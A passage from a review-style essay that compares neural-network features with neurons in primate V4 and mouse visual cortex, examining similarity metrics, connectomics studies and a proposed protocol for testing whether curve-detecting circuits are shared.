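Researchers who aren't looking for a feature are less likely to see it where it doesn't exist. But because this wasn't a deliberate test, nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a match, so it was possible to emphasise the frequency bias and give less weight to the fixed pattern.

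A fairly simple direct test would be to show mice the drawn patterns used on InceptionV1, with matched brightness and contrast, and then swap the fine and coarse sides. A high-low frequency detector should respond much more to one arrangement than the other, and should keep responding when either pattern shifts or is replaced by another of the same frequency. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment, without animals, by generating varied inputs that excite the fifteen network units and checking whether one side stays fixed, as it does in the mouse.

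## Do similarity scores for whole populations show that features are shared?

The comparisons so far matched single units with single cells, or a family of units with a group of cells. But much of the evidence researchers cite for a resemblance between networks and brains comes from comparing all the units in a layer with all the recorded cells or voxels in a brain area, and summarizing the match in one number. Some of these scores are impressive, but a layer can score well even if none of its units responds like any of the cells. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a brain and a network share curve detectors in particular.

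### Predicting a cell from a whole layer

The most common score is linear predictivity. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, then predict each cell's response to an image x as a weighted sum of the units' responses:

r̂(x) = β₀ + β₁u₁(x) + β₂u₂(x) + … + βₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the response of unit i. A layer often has more units than there are images, so many sets of weights would fit the recordings perfectly. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the prediction on images they left out of the fit. The score is the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses, usually averaged over cells.

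Noise lowers this correlation, because a cell responds a little differently each time the same image appears. A standard correction is

r_corrected = r / √ρ

where ρ is the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the cell's average responses. If r is 0.60 and ρ is 0.64, the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The model then explains 0.75², or about 56%, of the variance that any model could explain, instead of the 36% that the raw correlation suggests.

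The method became popular after work by Daniel Yamins and colleagues in 2013 and 2014, as *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts. Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify objects predicted responses in IT better than a network trained directly on the recordings. This suggested that object recognition had shaped IT. Anyone can now submit a network to Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that tests it on data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. The highest-scoring networks explain roughly half the variance in IT responses.

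Network layers also tend to match visual areas in the right order, with early layers predicting V1 best and later ones IT. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that this ordering rules out the possibility that scores are high only because a layer with enough units can fit anything. The ordering is good evidence against that possibility, but it provides little evidence about individual features, because any system that builds complex responses from simple ones might show the same order.

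### Comparing distances between images

Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting each cell. For every pair of images, i and j, it measures how far apart the responses are:

D(i, j) = √ Σₖ (rₖ(i) − rₖ(j))²

where k runs over the cells, voxels or units. (Some researchers use other distances, such as one minus a correlation.) With 62 images there are 1,891 pairs, and so 1,891 distances. Researchers calculate one such list for the brain and another for the network, and the correlation between the lists is the score. If a brain area responds similarly to two faces and very differently to a face and a chair, a good model should do the same.

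The two methods treat the proportions of features differently. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, give the example of two networks that have both learned Gabor filters. One has equal numbers for every orientation, while most of the other's units are tuned to a single orientation. Regression can correct the imbalance by changing the weights, but comparing distances can't, so the two networks get different scores even though they contain the same features. Yamins and Nayebi point out that duplicating some units has a similar effect.

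### Perfect scores without matching units

Both methods have a more serious limit, which a small example shows. Suppose a brain area has two cells. One signals feature a, how strongly an image contains a curve, and the other signals feature b, how red the image is. The two features vary independently, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A network layer has two units that carry mixtures of them:

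p = (a + b) / √2  and  q = (a − b) / √2

The table shows responses to four images, where negative values are below average.

| Image | Cell a | Cell b | Unit p | Unit q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red curve | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Grey curve | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red, no curve | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Grey, no curve | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Regression predicts both cells perfectly, because a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2. The distances also match perfectly, because the network's responses are the brain's responses rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, which leaves all distances unchanged. For example, the red curve and the grey curve are 2 apart in the brain area and √(1.41² + 1.41²) = 2 apart in the network.

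Yet neither unit behaves like either cell. The correlation between a and p is

corr(a, p) = cov(a, (a + b)/√2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

and no other pairing of a cell with a unit does better. Unit p responds most to red curves and only averagely to a grey one, so nobody who tested it would call it a curve detector. The mismatch grows with the number of features. If each unit mixed 100 independent features in equal parts, its correlation with any one of them would be at most 0.1, and both scores would still be perfect.

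Whether the network lacks a curve feature depends on the definition of a feature. Olah and colleagues allow any direction in a layer's activity to count, and (p + q)/√2 is such a direction, so by their definition the network has a curve feature spread over two units. But it carries every other mixture of a and b equally well, and the similarity scores don't distinguish between them. The scores show that two systems contain the same information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Showing that both single out curves requires further evidence, such as the tuning of individual units, sparse features of the kind that Gorton found in InceptionV1, or the weights that later layers apply to the signal.

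Regression also shares a weakness with comparisons of single units. Because features occur together in photographs, a weighted sum of texture units might predict the activity of a cell that responds to contours, even for photographs not used to fit the weights.

### Scores that keep track of units

A score can take single units seriously by refusing to mix them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose one that pairs elements of one system with elements of the other:

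s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list of responses of element i in one system, yⱼ is the list for element j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total matching that goes to this pair. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, and every element within a system has the same total share. If the systems are the same size, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If they differ in size, elements of the smaller one divide their shares among several partners.

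In the example above, the best pairing matches a with q and b with p. Both correlations are 0.71, so s is 0.71. Two systems with identical units would score 1.

Without the rule about equal shares, a large network can look similar to everything. Suppose systems X and Y have nothing in common, and a third system, Z, contains copies of the units in both. If each unit in X and Y is paired with its best match in Z, both systems match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5. Pospisil and colleagues' search of AlexNet for each V4 cell's best match had this weakness.

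Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether separately trained networks have similar units or only span the same space. They compared pairs of networks while gradually rotating the activity of one of them, as in the example. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotation would have made no difference on average if the units' tuning were arbitrary. This happened in both early and late layers, and for networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images. The units are therefore more alike than expected by chance, though far from identical.

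They then compared four networks with brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. With linear predictivity, the networks ranked much the same for three large divisions of the visual system, including two that are thought to be mainly for something other than recognising objects. Soft matching showed differences between the divisions. All four networks, which had learned to classify objects, fitted the division for object recognition best, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did. This suggests that regression is too flexible to test some claims about what a brain area does. But the brain data came from voxels, so the result doesn't show that individual units match individual cells.

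*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* compares individual motion-sensitive cells in area MT with networks that learned to compress and reconstruct their input. Versions with and without a hierarchy of internal variables predicted the cells' responses about equally well, but in the hierarchical version each cell depended on fewer of the network's variables. The hierarchical version therefore resembled the individual cells more closely, a difference that the prediction scores did not show.

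### Why units might line up

Researchers say that systems have privileged axes when their units match each other better than rotated versions of those units would. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report such axes in several brain systems. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The researchers also found that the axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring for later stages.

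Other evidence from human brain scans looks less favourable. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that different people's visual cortices share many dimensions of activity, but that most become visible only after a separate rotation for each person. Only about the first ten dimensions had a similar spatial layout across people. This doesn't directly contradict the idea that features are shared, because two people could have cells with the same tuning in slightly different places, and their voxels would then mix those cells differently. Imperfect anatomical alignment could also hide shared dimensions, as the study acknowledges.

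Privileged axes probably arise from rectification, which turns negative values into zero in each unit separately. In the example with curves and redness, cell b still responds after rectification to the red image without a curve and not to the grey one. But p and q are now both zero for these two images, so a weighted sum of them can no longer recover b.

Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into a theorem. Take two networks whose activity, measured before rectification, matches perfectly up to a linear map in two successive layers. Then every unit in the earlier layer that the task actually uses must have a partner in the other network with the same response, apart from scaling. A unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on some images and the next layer gives it some weight. The share of units with a partner is at least

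m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which a network of the same design could do the task. If a layer has 256 units and the task requires at least 200, at least 78% of them match. Harder tasks raise m and so leave less room for rotation.

A second theorem concerns minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units in any layer. If two such networks match linearly at their last layer, their units must also match in the earlier layers, except for sets of weights that a random choice would almost never hit. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They have also proved approximate versions of the theorem, whose guarantees weaken as the match gets worse.

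If these conditions hold for the visual cortex, a good regression score would be much better evidence for shared features than the rotation example implies. But the guarantee is strongest when the linear match is nearly perfect, and networks explain only about half the variance in IT. Yamins and Nayebi say that future work must establish whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the exceptional weights. Physiologists also record electrical pulses, which correspond more closely to a unit's output after rectification. Even AlexNet-like networks that differ only in their random starting weights match each other much less well after rectification than just before it.

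In this theory, a transformer's residual stream, the main channel of communication between its layers, has no privileged axes, although the components that read from it and write to it do. A search for curve detectors among the stream's individual coordinates could therefore fail even if the transformer has a clear curve feature elsewhere.

### Dimensions that networks share with human cortex

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, asked whether the dimensions that many networks share are also the ones that resemble the brain. They split each layer's activity into principal components, which are directions at right angles, ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They used four sets of networks, and the networks within each set differed in only one respect.

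| What differed within the set | Networks | Dimensions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 |
| Random weights, with no training | 20 | 9,413 |

Each dimension received two scores. Universality measures how well the other networks in the set predict the dimension by regression, and brain similarity measures how well scans of human visual cortex predict it. The scans came from eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs.

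Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. In the trained networks, a small group scored high on both, and almost every dimension that resembled the brain was also common among networks. The pattern was much the same in every layer and whether the networks differed in starting weights, architecture or task. Untrained networks also had common dimensions, but these resembled the brain much less, so passing photographs through layers of filters doesn't fully explain the result.

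These dimensions capture more than simple image properties. In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal ones grouped photographs by whether they showed people, animals, food or sports. Distances between photographs in a map of these 100 dimensions correlated at 0.35 with distances between the meanings of their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

This is some of the best evidence that trained networks and human vision converge on something. It also shows that the usual scores test only a small part of a network. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its representational similarity analysis score stayed about the same or rose slightly. Fel and colleagues needed six patterns of activity to describe a curve's orientation alone in InceptionV1. A score that doesn't fall when only five dimensions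 remain is very unlikely to depend on a full family of curve detectors.

Two choices in the method make it even less informative about curves. A principal component can mix several features, just as p mixes curves with redness. Chen and Bonner also kept only each unit's largest response anywhere in the image, which discards position. Many V4 cells respond to a fragment at a particular place on an object, and the scores could not show whether networks do the same.

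Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, even when they have learned both. A similarity score that gives more weight to strongly represented features would then mostly reflect the simple ones. A brain and a network could score high because they share simple features, even if they compute complex ones quite differently. They could also share a complex feature that contributes almost nothing to the score.

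*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used a different method, which splits activity into non-negative dimensions that are easier to interpret. The dimensions that recurred most often across 162 models predicted both activity in macaque IT and human similarity judgements better than model-specific dimensions did. This makes it less likely that the convergence is an artifact of principal components. But the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to each model's own distances between images, so much of what a network represents is not shared.

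### Different networks, similar scores

If a score tested specific features, very different networks should often get different scores. Storrs and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare human IT with nine convolutional networks of 8 to 201 layers. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 images of faces, objects and places. They also tested a version of each network with its main dimensions reweighted to fit the brain data, always using images and people left out of the fitting.

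| Network | Share of explainable variance in human IT |
|---|---|
| Untrained, not reweighted | 12% |
| Untrained, reweighted | 21% |
| Trained, not reweighted | about 20% |
| Trained and reweighted | 48% |

After training and reweighting, the networks differed from each other no more than people did. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at classifying objects was significantly related to how well it matched the brain scans. Three networks did not differ significantly from one person's scans in how well they predicted another's, but this is a modest achievement with so few images and such noisy data.

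Reweighting more than doubled the score of the trained networks. Storrs and colleagues infer that training gives the networks useful features in the wrong proportions, which is plausible because reweighting helped untrained networks much less. The increase also means that a large part of the final match came from the brain data, not from the networks alone. In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared a much larger collection of networks and likewise found that very different designs predicted human visual cortex about equally well.

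These ties might arise because all good networks learn the features that the brain uses, which would fit Chen and Bonner's results, or because the score is too coarse to reflect the features on which the networks differ. We can't tell from a tie which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

Recordings from single cells reveal more differences. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) predicted the responses of 342 V1 cells and 202 V4 cells in two macaques to greyscale photographs. They used 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task, such as finding edges, estimating depth or naming scenes.

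In V1, networks trained on quite different tasks predicted the cells almost equally well, with correlations of up to 0.69. In V4 the task mattered more. Networks trained to classify scenes (0.412) and objects (0.409) predicted the cells best, but their lead over the next tasks was small. A network trained to find edges did no better than an untrained one. Several tasks that involve the three-dimensional structure of a scene gave about 81% of the improvement that scene classification gave over an untrained network. This fits the preference of some V4 cells for solid shapes.

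The best of the 23 networks explained only about 12.5% of the explainable variance in V4, compared with about 50% in V1. Networks trained on ImageNet did better. The best of them, which had learned to give stable answers to images slightly altered to cause errors, reached a correlation of 0.479.

Standard networks often classify objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Cadena and colleagues tested a network trained to rely more on shape, and it predicted V4 responses no better than an ordinary network with the same architecture. If linear predictivity were sensitive to how well a network represents outlines, and V4 cells mostly encoded outlines, one might expect the shape-trained network to do better. The score doesn't show whether V4 cells use texture about as much as the ordinary network's units do, which the recordings with natural patches make plausible, or whether the two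 networks contain similar outline features and differ only in how later layers use them.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Scores based on photographs mostly test what a system responds to, but it can also be tested for the changes it ignores. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated "model metamers", images that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does. If the network ignored the same changes that people do, people should recognise the same object in both images. They usually could not when the metamers were generated from the later layers of many networks.

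This finding is compatible with Bashivan and colleagues' success in driving V4 sites with artificial images. A network can contain information about what makes a V4 site fire and still respond the same way to images that people see as different. But sharing a feature also means ignoring much the same differences between images. Prediction scores can miss a mismatch in what is ignored, because a set of photographs contains few pairs that produce the same response in a network but look different to people.

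In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected more broadly that predicting responses to large collections of images reveals little about mechanism, because nobody has varied the possible causes independently. Psychologists usually test a hypothesis by changing one property and holding others fixed, and networks did much worse on tests of that kind. Several replies defended networks as a way to state many different hypotheses, rather than a single theory that one failure would refute. Others argued that the field needs models that work on any image, and common benchmarks for comparing them. Such benchmarks can include controlled experiments.

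The objection seems right about shared features. The most informative evidence about curves came from controlled images, such as arcs compared with Π-shapes or a silhouette turned by 180 degrees. A correlation averaged over thousands of photographs could stay almost unchanged if a network failed all of those tests. The replies are right that this is a reason to improve the benchmarks, not abandon them. A high score shows only that a layer may share a cell's feature, but low scores are already useful. If no weighted sum of the layer's units predicts the cell's reliable responses, even with enough images to fit the weights, the layer probably lacks that feature in any simple form.

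### Better networks, no better match

Early results suggested that networks would become more brain-like as engineers made them more accurate. But Linsley and colleagues show that the match with IT on Brain-Score improved only until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and then began to fall.

Brain-Score includes networks of uncertain origin, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a standard public library. They used recordings that show how IT cells respond to different parts of the same photograph. The match again rose with accuracy and then fell. Of the networks, 111 classified objects about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate than people. One of the four, released in 2023, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, architecture nor training data explained which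 ones matched the brain best.

Their third comparison used maps showing which parts of each photograph people consider important for recognising the object. The network that agreed most with people captured about half the variance in these maps. More accurate networks agreed much less, because they relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks. Training a network to use the same parts as people also improved its match with IT. This suggests that the problem comes from what recent networks learn rather than from artificial networks in general.

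Gokce and Schrimpf trained several hundred networks under controlled conditions, varying their size and the amount of training data. As networks grew, the neural match levelled off, while the match with human behaviour kept improving. A plateau in the neural match is less alarming than a decline. The two studies probably differ on behaviour because they measured it differently. A network could make increasingly human choices while relying on different parts of the image than people do. Both studies imply that adding size and data to current methods won't make networks match the visual cortex much better.

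The plateau is a problem for the argument that hard tasks force brains and networks to converge. If more demanding training leaves fewer solutions, the most capable networks should be the most brain-like. Yamins and Nayebi could reply that their strongest theorem covers only minimal networks, and that very large ones may be able to use solutions that a brain lacks the resources for. The theorem would then be least informative about the most capable networks.

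Newer networks may still have curve detectors despite these results. The measurements concern IT and the whole process leading to a decision, so a network could keep the same early features while its later layers combine them in ways that no longer resemble the brain. Wube and colleagues' results for ConvNeXT even hint at a closer resemblance to V4 in one respect. A single score for a network would not show that it had become more like the brain in some respects and less like it in others.

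## What would it take to show that the circuits are comparable?

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that, to establish universality, researchers would need to characterise several features and show that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. Researchers would then need to find the features across several layers of each model and show that the same structure of weights forms between them. Olah and colleagues conceded that their own evidence was only anecdotal.

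Showing that two circuits are comparable is much harder when one of them is in a brain. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven arguments that InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves. Four rely only on the detectors' responses to optimised images, photographs, drawn shapes and rotated photographs, so physiologists can use all four in V4. The other three require the network's weights, because they concern how the network builds the feature, how later units use it, and whether a handwritten circuit can replace it.

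The protocol below adapts the standard to curves in V4. Steps 1 to 4 test whether the feature is the same, steps 5 to 7 whether both systems build it the same way, and step 8 whether they use it the same way.

| Step | Result that would count against sharing |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the definition, images and pass mark before recording | Too few V4 cells meet the definition to cover all curve orientations |
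| 2. Include rival shapes | The cells respond to corners, short bars or Π-shapes as strongly as to arcs |
| 3. Match single units to single cells | Pairs that agree on one set of images disagree on the next |
| 4. Compare the matches with baselines | Curve units resemble V4 cells much less than another monkey's cells do, or no more than an untrained network's units do |
| 5. Predict which pieces of contour excite and which suppress the cell | A piece has the same effect whether or not it lies along the arc |
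| 6. Trace the inputs | Cells tuned to pieces of the arc make no more synapses onto the curve cell than similar cells tuned to other pieces |
| 7. Silence some inputs | The response to the arc falls equally whichever inputs are missing |
| 8. Follow the signal onwards | Later responses to circles and other curved shapes don't change when the curve cells fall silent |

### Definition and images

Different studies of V4 have counted a cell as curve-selective if it preferred arcs to corners, some curve orientations to others, or curved gratings to straight ones. Anyone comparing V4 with a network could therefore pick the definition that gives the best match. It would be better to choose one definition, test it on InceptionV1, where testing is easy, and only then record from V4. For example, the definition might require the best arc to drive a cell or unit at least 1.5 times as strongly as the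 best rival shape. If the ten curve units in layer 3b failed this test, the definition would need changing before any recordings were made.

Each comparison shape should rule out a particular alternative explanation for a cell's response to curves. Π-shapes test whether the cell merely responds to a mixture of orientations, short bars test for end-stopping, and corners test for a general preference for bends. Moving the opposite curve around the receptive field in small steps tests what kind of inhibition the cell receives.

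This experiment is feasible in an animal. Arcs at 24 orientations, three radii and five positions make 360 images, and four rival shapes with 360 versions each bring the total to 1,800. Showing each image ten times, for a fifth of a second each time, takes an hour. Another session should then use photographs, because a cell that prefers arcs to the other drawn shapes could still prefer eyes or textures to arcs.

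### How good a match should we expect?

A correlation of 0.6 between a unit and a cell means little until we know how well cells in two monkeys match. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. They choose a distance M between two sets of responses and compare two lists:

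- M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals i and j
- M(X_m, Xᵢ) for the model m and every animal i

Feather and colleagues first correct the distances for noise. The model passes if its distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the distances between animals, and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two lists of distances. The complete test also requires similar behaviour.

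In common tests, some networks already predict the responses of cells in macaque IT about 90% as well as other animals' cells do. Such a network may still explain only half the variance in those responses. If one monkey's cells explained 55% of the variance in another's, a network that explained 50% would score 91%. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

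Their test would need more monkeys than most V4 studies have. With three monkeys, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Two groups of three numbers can be ranked in 20 ways, so even if the model's distances are the three largest, a two-sided rank-sum test gives p = 2/20 = 0.1. No model could therefore fail this part of the test at the usual 5% level. For curves, it would be safer to set a margin in advance, for instance by requiring units to match cells at least 80% as well as cells in two monkeys match each other.

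### One-to-one matches and looser ones

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, argue that requiring the network to have a matching unit for every V4 curve cell is too strict, because brains also differ from one another. The number of cells in the human neocortex, for example, can vary by a factor of two. They propose comparing a model with a brain using the "inter-animal transform class", the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between animals as accurately as possible.

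To estimate it, they started with networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The best candidate was

ŷ = g(A · g⁻¹(x) + c), with g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

where x lists the responses of one network's units and ŷ the predicted responses of the other's. The function g is a smooth form of rectification that never quite reaches zero, so it has an inverse. The transform undoes g, applies a weighted sum with fitted weights A and constants c, and then applies g again. It predicted responses better than ordinary regression did, and a far more flexible seven-layer network did little better. Soft matching, which pairs single units, did worst.

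Thobani and colleagues found a similar order in electrical recordings from 31 mice, using an approximate version of the transform. In human brain scans, ordinary regression did best, perhaps because voxels blur the effect of rectification.

Soft matching could fail in mice simply because electrodes record so few cells that they usually miss a given cell's exact counterpart. Missing data can't explain the result in the simulated networks, though, because the researchers could measure every unit. If even two copies of one network don't match unit for unit, it would be unreasonable to require such a match between a network and a monkey's brain.

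The looser transform has the opposite problem. Because A can mix units freely, the earlier example of a network whose units each combine curves with redness would pass. Thobani and colleagues suggest a stricter version that permits only some mixtures, but have not built it. For curves, a natural compromise is to predict each V4 curve cell from the network's curve features alone. A cell tuned to an angle between those of two units could still be matched, but texture and colour units couldn't make up for a missing curve feature.

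Thobani and colleagues also recommend predicting in both directions. When they used networks to predict human brain scans, the networks scored about the same. The scores differed clearly when they used the scans to predict the networks' units, and were higher for networks trained to keep units with similar responses close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. A network can predict the brain well even if many of its units have no counterpart there, but the brain's responses won't predict those units. Predicting a network's units from V4 would be less reliable because the number of recorded cells is small.

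Two further baselines would show whether the method is too strict or too lenient. It should match the curve units of two separately trained copies of InceptionV1, and it should not find a curve family in an untrained copy. Every comparison should also use the same number of candidates, because having more candidates gives a large network an advantage, as it did when Pospisil and colleagues searched AlexNet.

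### Which pieces excite and which suppress

Researchers can use recordings to test the tangent algorithm before they trace any synapses. They could show the cell a faint version of its preferred arc, add a short line segment, and repeat this with the segment at many positions and orientations. The faint arc keeps the cell firing, so suppression is visible as a drop in firing. The result is a map E(θ, d) of how a segment with orientation θ at position d changes the response.

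If a cell uses the tangent algorithm, E should be highest where the segment runs in the direction of the arc. An end-stopped cell should respond less when segments extend a line past the ends of its receptive field. The network's units should be tested the same way, because comparing E with their raw weights would ignore the effects of rectification and earlier layers.

Another test is whether images generated using a network can control a cell's firing. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differed when used to generate images that precisely control firing. For curves, one could find the small change to an arc that most raises or lowers a unit's response, then show both versions to the matching cell. The cell could well respond differently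 from the unit, because InceptionV1's curve units are sensitive to barely visible changes.

The wiring could differ even if the maps agree perfectly, because neither E nor Hubel and Wiesel's maps can separate inhibition from lost excitation.

### Testing the wiring

Suppose researchers had recorded from a curve cell and many of its possible inputs, and then mapped the synapses between them. A simple model for the expected number of excitatory synapses N from one cell onto the curve cell would be

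N = L · exp(a + bW + cS)

L is the length over which the input cell's axon runs close to the curve cell's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. W is the weight InceptionV1 gives to an input with the same orientation and position, and S is how similarly the two cells respond to images in general. The constants a, b and c come from the fit.

A value of b clearly above zero would support the comparison. Cells with similar responses tend to connect anyway, and the term cS accounts for that. With b = 0.7, an input with a weight of 1 would make about twice as many synapses per millimetre as one with a weight of 0. Replacing W with the connections of an end-stopping model would show whether that circuit predicts the synapses better. Inhibition needs a separate analysis because, in the cortex, it comes from different cells than excitation does.

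A connection may exist but contribute little to the response, so the next step is to silence inputs. In the toy arch detector, removing the input for the top of the arch cuts the response from 2.5 to 1.5. In a monkey, one could silence a small patch of V2 whose cells share a preferred orientation and a position in the visual field, then move the arc across that position. If V4 follows the tangent algorithm, the curve cell's response should drop most when the part of the arc at that position matches the patch's preferred orientation. A similar drop for every placement of the arc would suggest that the patch provides only general excitation.

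Experimenters can also test how later stages use the signal by adding activity. Valibeigi's *Toward a V4 visual prosthesis* describes an experiment in which a macaque judges whether a noisy pattern consists of rings or spokes. On some trials, a weak current stimulates a cluster of V4 cells that prefer one of the patterns, either at one spot or along a longer stretch. If perception pools the whole cluster, stimulating more of it should shift the animal's choices further. The results are not yet out. A shift would show that the signal affects perception, but not that IT builds circles from it as InceptionV1's later layers do.

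### What wiring has revealed in flies

Research on the fruit fly shows how a wiring map can guide experiments on a circuit. The fly's T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in one direction. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* recounts how electron microscopy revealed that different types of cell contact T4 and T5 cells at different points along their dendrites. This arrangement suggested ways the cells might compute direction, and led to a decade of experiments to test them.

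Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the fly's measured connections. Those measurements did not include the strength of individual synapses or how each cell responds over time, so they set these by training the network to detect motion. The trained network correctly predicted which cells respond to brightening and which to darkening, and the direction selectivity of T4 and T5 cells.

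This is a much closer comparison than any between InceptionV1 and V4, because the network's units correspond to known cells. But the researchers copied the wiring from the fly, so the result can't show that brains and networks arrive at the same wiring independently. It does suggest that a connectome and a plausible task together can explain much of what cells do.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked in the other direction, using the fly's wiring to predict unknown responses. He predicted that three types of Dm3 cell and three types of TmY cell signal the local orientation of a pattern. He also conjectured that the cells receiving signals from the TmY types combine oriented features, responding to two orientations together or to either one.

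That would be a step from edges towards more complex shapes in an animal very distantly related to monkeys. Researchers could test the prediction by recording from these cells while a fly views bars at different angles. Equal responses to every angle would refute it, even if the wiring looks convincing.

### What wiring has revealed in mice

The MICrONS project produced the largest dataset that combines wiring with responses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that researchers imaged the responses of about 75,000 cells in an awake mouse as it watched videos. They then used an electron microscope to map more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue.

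Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used it to ask which excitatory cells connect. They checked the axons of 148 cells and identified 4,811 receiving cells with known responses. For each sending cell, they compared the receiving cells with "near misses", whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and with more distant cells in the same area.

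Cells that received synapses from a given cell responded most like it. Cells that its axon passed close to without forming a synapse were less similar, and distant cells were the least similar. This like-to-like rule held within V1, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. The comparison with nearby unconnected cells matters because axons tend to grow towards regions with similar cells, so connected cells could be more similar than distant ones even if synapses formed at random wherever two cells met.

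The researchers then used a digital twin to separate what each cell responds to from where its receptive field lies. Among cells close enough to connect, those that preferred similar features were more likely to form synapses, but those with nearby receptive fields generally were not. The effects are real but small. For example, similarity in overall responses had a correlation of only 0.03 with synapse size.

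In InceptionV1, early curve detectors likewise excite later ones with similar preferences. But this like-to-like rule would also hold in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells, and in many circuits that don't detect curves. Under the tangent algorithm, the orientation an input should prefer depends on its position along the arc. A measure of overall similarity can't reveal this pattern, and neither can an analysis that treats orientation and position separately.

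Ding, Fahey and colleagues found the same rule in an artificial network with 1,000 units that exchange signals repeatedly. It appeared as the network learned a simple image-classification task, and removing like-to-like connections harmed accuracy more than removing equally strong random ones. This is a parallel in wiring, but the researchers expect the rule in any network where connections make units respond more alike and learning favours similar responses to similar images. Finding such a general rule in two systems is therefore weak evidence that they share a particular circuit.

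The study has other limits. It uses data from one mouse, covers only excitatory cells, and includes many incomplete axon reconstructions. Missed connections would be counted as near misses, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger.

### Do receiving cells become more invariant?

The study by Ding, Tran and colleagues that found two-part receptive fields in mouse V1 also analysed MICrONS. (The two studies share many authors, but their lead authors are different people named Ding.) The team compared 706 connected pairs, formed by 19 sending cells and 570 receiving cells in the upper layers of V1, with 18,162 near misses. They measured a cell's invariance by how much its varied exciting inputs differ from one another, scaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1.

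On average, receiving cells scored 0.16 higher than the cells that sent them input. For near misses the difference was 0.14, which was only just significantly smaller (p = 0.04). Ding, Tran and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy within V1, in which cells gain invariance from less invariant inputs, much as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells.

Their other results suggest a more limited interpretation. Receiving cells were no more invariant than near misses, but less invariant sending cells made more synapses per millimetre. This difference in synapse rate alone can produce the gap. Suppose one sending cell has an invariance score of 0.2, another has 0.4, and all their neighbours have 0.5. If both sending cells have equally many near misses, the average increase for near misses is 0.2. If the first cell makes three-quarters of the connections, the average increase for connected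 pairs is 0.25, even though neither cell connects preferentially to more invariant partners.

So the data support the claim that less invariant cells send more connections to their neighbours, but they don't yet show that a receiving cell becomes invariant by combining those connections. Showing that would require knowing many inputs to the same cell, and 706 pairs among 570 receiving cells give an average of only about 1.2 known inputs per cell.

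The same shortage prevents a test of the high-low frequency circuit. Researchers would need to identify dozens of inputs to one two-part cell in a mouse and see whether the inputs' preferred frequencies divide between the two sides as they do in InceptionV1. More proofreading of the existing tissue could make this possible.

### Monkey V4

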